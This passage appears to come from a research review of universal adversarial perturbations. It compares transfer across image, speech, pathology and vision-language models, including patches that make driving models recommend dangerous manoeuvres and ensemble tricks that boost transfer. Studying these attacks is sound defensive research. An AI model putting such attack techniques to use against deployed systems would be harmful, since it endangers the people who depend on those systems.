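Park and colleagues measured how much a perturbation can teach a network about the class it imitates. They used targeted perturbations and ten broad categories of ImageNet photographs, such as "dog" and "truck", each made up of six ImageNet classes. Their test, which they took from an earlier study by Ilyas and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and pick a target category at random, for example "truck".
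2. Add a perturbation that makes a trained ResNet-18 label the dog "truck".
3. Change the photograph's label to "truck", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new ResNet-18 on these images and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

Since the targets are random, the original photographs don't help predict the new labels. A network that learns to recognise real trucks from this training set must therefore do so from the perturbations. Guessing would give an accuracy of 10%.

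| Images sharing a perturbation (K) | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 points |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 points |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 points |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 points |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 points |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 points |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 points |

These figures measure useful signal in the perturbations, not attack success. Park and colleagues left out of the training set any images on which the universal perturbations failed, so even at large K, where the new network learned so little from the perturbations, every image it trained on had fooled the original network.

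Accuracy rises by four points between K = 2 and K = 4, but this may be chance because the paper gives no margins of error. The reported drop from K = 1 to K = 2 is probably slightly overstated, because Park and colleagues reported the best of 12 training settings for K = 1 but used one fixed setting for the other values. Fully universal perturbations tuned the same way as K = 1 gave 23.2%, about four points more than K = 256, so tuning is unlikely to explain the 17-point drop.

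Sharing a perturbation between two images changes what it contains as well as how strongly it acts on each image. To test whether sharing simply leaves each image with half the budget, Park and colleagues halved the budget of the image-specific perturbations, and accuracy rose slightly, to 76.6%. They also checked whether the universal training sets contained too few different perturbations to learn from, but adding more raised accuracy only marginally.

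Limiting the variety of the images used to make each perturbation recovered little of the lost signal in this test. Accuracy was 23.9% when each perturbation came from images of a single category, such as dogs, and 27.1% when it came from a single original class, such as one breed of terrier. These are gains of at most four points over universal perturbations, which trail image-specific ones by 51 points.

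Universal perturbations still contain some signal, but it is weak. A classifier built on a network with random, untrained weights does better, with over 30% accuracy. Some of the signal might come from large, obvious features, such as a bird's outline, that a small perturbation only strengthens slightly. Park and colleagues therefore assigned labels so that these features in the photographs pointed to the wrong category. Accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1% in the L∞ version, still well above guessing.

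### Recognisable shapes

When magnified, the fully universal perturbations show dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms and the outlines of cars, depending on the target. In a series of perturbations for the target "bird", the shapes become obvious only from about K = 64. Most of the useful signal is already gone by K = 32, so the appearance of the shapes can't have caused its loss.

The parts of a perturbation that people recognise affect the network most. Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches from a perturbation and tested each one alone. Judging by eye, they found that the patches with the highest success rates looked most like the target. The weaker patches still matter, because replacing them with copies of strong ones lowered the success of the whole perturbation.

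Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when Park and colleagues shifted them by more than eight pixels, while image-specific ones dropped to the 10% chance level. This follows from universality if the network treats a photograph and a shifted copy alike. A universal perturbation should work on the shifted copy too, and shifting the perturbed copy back gives the original photograph with a shifted perturbation, which should therefore also work.

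This tolerance changes how to read the finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that five perturbations for GoogLeNet were nearly at right angles to one another. They took the angles as a sign of diversity. Park and colleagues doubt this interpretation because perturbations can differ pixel by pixel and still have similar content. For example, two copies of the same faint bird's head in different places could be almost at right angles.

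Perturbations computed from K altered versions of a single photograph contained similar but fainter shapes, so the shapes can appear without many different photographs. These perturbations also transferred to other models, though less well than those computed from different photographs.

Untargeted perturbations vary more. Zhang and colleagues found that their class-discriminative perturbations, which attack some classes and spare the rest, looked like random noise for VGG networks and had a pattern that people could not interpret for ResNets. Huang and colleagues found recognisable patterns in untargeted perturbations for CLIP, often resembling buildings with scraps of text. Computing the perturbation from more models made the patterns clearer and the attack stronger. But the CLIP models associated these patterns with unrelated concepts such as cheese, so what a person sees in a perturbation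 can differ from what a model associates with it.

### Transfer in the speech study

Vadillo and Santana tested their perturbations on a second speech-command network, which has the same architecture as the first but different weights and a different way of computing frequency features. The table gives unweighted averages on held-out recordings. Loudness is the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's peak.

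| Level | First network | Second network | Second as a share of first | Peak loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one class | 66% | 23% | 35% | −41.6 dB |
| 2, two classes | 53% | 29% | 56% | −41.7 dB |
| 3, all twelve classes | 51% | 39% | 77% | −36.4 dB |

Success on the second network rises with the level, while success on the first falls. Vadillo and Santana suggest that a perturbation that has to work on more classes also generalises better to other models. The rise from Level 1 to Level 3 appears in ten of the twelve classes, all except "yes" and "left". For "no", success on the second network rises from 7% to 51%.

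As with the first network, a fairer comparison of the levels uses only the six pairs tested at Level 2. With the two classes in each pair weighted equally, success on the second network is 24% at Level 1, 29% at Level 2 and 45% at Level 3. Most of the increase comes in the step from two classes to twelve, where success on the first network hardly changed. The increase from one class to two is small and appears in only four of the six pairs.

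The large increase coincides with the perturbation getting about 5 decibels louder. Louder perturbations may disturb any network more, and the study doesn't report how often random noise of the same loudness changes the second network's answers. The increase from Level 1 to Level 2 doesn't have this problem, because the average loudness is the same, but it is too small and uneven to establish a trend.

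Loudness is unlikely to explain all the differences in transfer. Among the Level 2 perturbations, the one for "no" and "go" has the lowest peak and the best transfer, at 49%. The Level 3 perturbation has a peak about 9 decibels higher but reached only 51% on the same two words. The perturbation for "no" and "up" is louder than the one for "no" and "go" and fooled the first network about as often, but it transferred to only 9% of recordings.

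Transfer may depend more on the label that a perturbation favours than on the number of classes it was made for. "Left" was probably the dominant class of the Level 3 perturbation on the first network, where no "left" recordings changed label. Only 0.3% of them changed label on the second network, which suggests that "left" dominated there too. The perturbation for "yes" and "left" shows the same pattern, fooling the second network on 65% of "yes" recordings and no "left" recordings. If both networks recognise "left" by similar features, a perturbation that supplies those features should transfer well however many classes it was made for. Comparing the wrong labels that the two networks assign would test this.

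The Level 3 average also comes from a single perturbation, whereas the Level 1 average covers twelve and the Level 2 average six. Another Level 3 perturbation, perhaps with a different dominant class, could transfer much better or worse. Repeating the test on the second network with several perturbations from each level, all scaled to the same loudness, would address both problems.

### Why universal image perturbations transferred less

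Park and colleagues computed perturbations for one ResNet-18 and tested them on a VGG16 and on a second ResNet-18 trained from a different random start. For every target category, image-specific perturbations transferred better to both networks than universal ones with the same budget.

This doesn't contradict the speech result, because the two studies compare different things. Vadillo and Santana varied the number of classes and kept about 1,000 recordings per perturbation at every level. Park and colleagues compared K = 1 with a large K. Transfer could fall when many images share a perturbation instead of one, then rise as those images come from more classes. Neither study tested both changes. Park and colleagues made single-class perturbations for their training test but reported no transfer results for them.

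Park and colleagues take transfer as further evidence that perturbations contain signal that different networks share. In their training test, single-class perturbations contained slightly more signal than fully universal ones, so they should transfer slightly better. In speech, however, they transferred worse. But the difference in signal was very small, and the speech experiments used different data, networks and goals.

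Differences in how the studies counted transfer don't explain the disagreement. Park and colleagues counted only images on which the perturbation had fooled the first network. Suppose a universal perturbation fools the first network on 70 of 100 images, and the second on 30 of those 70 and 3 of the other 30. Their method gives a transfer rate of 43%, but the rate over all images is 33%. An image-specific attack that always succeeds on the first network has the same rate either way. Their method therefore favours universal perturbations, as long as images that fool one network are more likely to fool the other. The universal perturbations still did worse. Adjusting the speech results for success on the first network would also widen the disagreement, since the share retained rises from 35% to 77%.

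Whether the attack is targeted may matter more. In Park and colleagues' test, the second network has to give the label the attacker chose, while in the speech study any wrong label counts. Untargeted universal perturbations can transfer with little loss. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, a CIFAR-10 attack made for VGG-19 caused a 61.2% error rate on ResNet-101, only 5.4 points lower than on VGG-19. But both kinds of perturbation that Park and colleagues compared were targeted, so the stricter definition of success can't by itself explain why the universal ones did worse. Repeating the test with untargeted perturbations would show whether the gap remains.

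*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021), another paper on images, also describes fixed perturbations as limited in how well they generalise to other data and models. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) uses a trained generator, which it calls a "universal function", to produce a different perturbation for each image. It reports that the generator beat an image-specific attack by 46.6 points on average on ordinary networks the generator had not used. This doesn't contradict the finding that fixed perturbations transfer poorly, because the images don't share a perturbation.

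### Transfer between image networks

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their six ImageNet perturbations on all six networks, with an L∞ budget of 10. The table summarises the fooling rates.

| Network attacked | Same network | Average on the other five | Range on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 50.4% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 49.9% | 39.9–74.0% |
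| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 42.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 62.4% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 61.3% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 47.1% | 45.5–50.5% |

The average fooling rate dropped from 84% on the network under attack to 52% on the others. The perturbations for VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the weakest on their own networks but transferred best, so success on one network poorly predicts success on the rest.

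Class-discriminative perturbations transfer even less evenly. Zhang and colleagues attacked three aircraft classes on two VGG networks and two ResNets, and report that perturbations made for the ResNets transferred well to the VGG networks but hardly at all in the other direction. The reported figures probably exaggerate this difference. Each entry for a transferred perturbation lists the source network's clean accuracy, and the fall in accuracy seems to be measured from that figure instead of the tested network's own clean accuracy. The last column corrects for this.

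| Perturbation made for | Tested on | Reported fall in accuracy | Fall from the tested network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | ResNet | 1–7 points | 8–10 points |
| ResNet | VGG | 41–55 points | 38–47 points |
| VGG | the other VGG | 40–47 points | 43–44 points |
| ResNet | the other ResNet | 21–35 points | 23–33 points |

The asymmetry remains after the correction. Perturbations made for a ResNet also did more damage to VGG networks than to the other ResNet, which suggests that the VGG networks were easier to fool. In the 2016 results, however, the VGG-16 perturbation fooled ResNet-152 on 63% of images, while the ResNet-152 perturbation fooled VGG-16 on only 47%. The reason for the reversal is unclear because the two attacks used different budgets, searches and measures of success, and only one tried to spare other classes.

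Selectivity transfers only partly to other networks. The perturbation for ResNet-152 lowered that network's accuracy by 79 points for aircraft and 16 points for the spared classes. On VGG16, the reported drops were 55 and 25 points. An attacker who wants to avoid attention therefore has less control over which classes are affected on an unfamiliar network.

### Foundation and vision-language models

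Recent attacks still transfer between large models, but how well they transfer varies widely between pairs. In the pathology study, the universal perturbation that Wang and colleagues made for UNI2-h cut that model's accuracy to 12.3%. It also cut the accuracy of two other pathology models, Virchow2 and Prov-Gigapath, from about 97% to 25.5% and 48.7%, respectively. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. All the models are vision transformers, which divide an image into squares, and the perturbation often shows a grid aligned with those squares. Some of the transfer may therefore come from this shared design, but Wang and colleagues did not test networks without it.

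A stronger attack on the source model, the one used to compute the perturbation, can transfer less well to other models. As Wang and colleagues increased the step size of their search, the damage to their source model, UNI2-h, kept growing, but the damage to other models peaked at a medium step size and then shrank.

*One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) attacked six vision-language models that match images with captions, using one image perturbation with a budget of 12/255 and one substitute word for the caption. When the models had to find the caption for an image, the attack broke on average 89% of correct matches on the source model and 36% on the other models. The perturbation for a CLIP model with a convolutional image network broke the most matches on its own model (96.5%) and the fewest on other models (25%).

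Fang et al. and Huang et al. both found that attacks transfer better from vision transformers to convolutional networks than the reverse. Between two CLIP models, for instance, Fang et al. measured a success rate of 66% from the transformer to the convolutional network and 41% in the other direction.

An attacker can improve transfer by computing the perturbation from several models at once. Huang and colleagues tested theirs on nine CLIP models that they had not used in the search:

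| Models available to the search | Average success on the nine other models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

The gains shrink as the number of models grows, much as success on unseen images levels off when K is large. At each step, the search uses only some of the models and favours those the perturbation does not yet fool. Choosing them at random instead lowered success with 16 models by only about two points, so most of the benefit comes from having more models.

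Using more models to find a shared perturbation can weaken its effect on each one, as using more images can. When Wang and colleagues used more pathology models in the search, the attack worked more evenly on models left out of the search but did less damage to each model included in it.

A poor search can hide the benefit of making one perturbation for several models. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, placed adversarial patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards to make three vision-language models recommend dangerous driving manoeuvres. At a crosswalk, patches made for one model succeeded on 72% to 84% of video frames with that model and 58% to 72% with the others. A patch made for all three models succeeded on 64% to 70%. The patch made only for one of the models, LeapVAD,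 did better than the shared patch on all three, so the search for the shared patch had missed a better solution.

Fernandez and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a patch's success rate on a new model by its success rate on the model it was made for. This measure favours patches that are weak on their original model. LeapVAD's patch has the best transfer score partly because it had the lowest success rate on its own model. By the paper's definition, that patch should score 1.01 on the OmniDrive model, but the paper lists 0.85, which comes from dividing by the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch.

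*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested universal patches on other vision-language models and on the same model with images from other datasets. The patches transferred better between models than between datasets, which the paper attributes to differences between the images.
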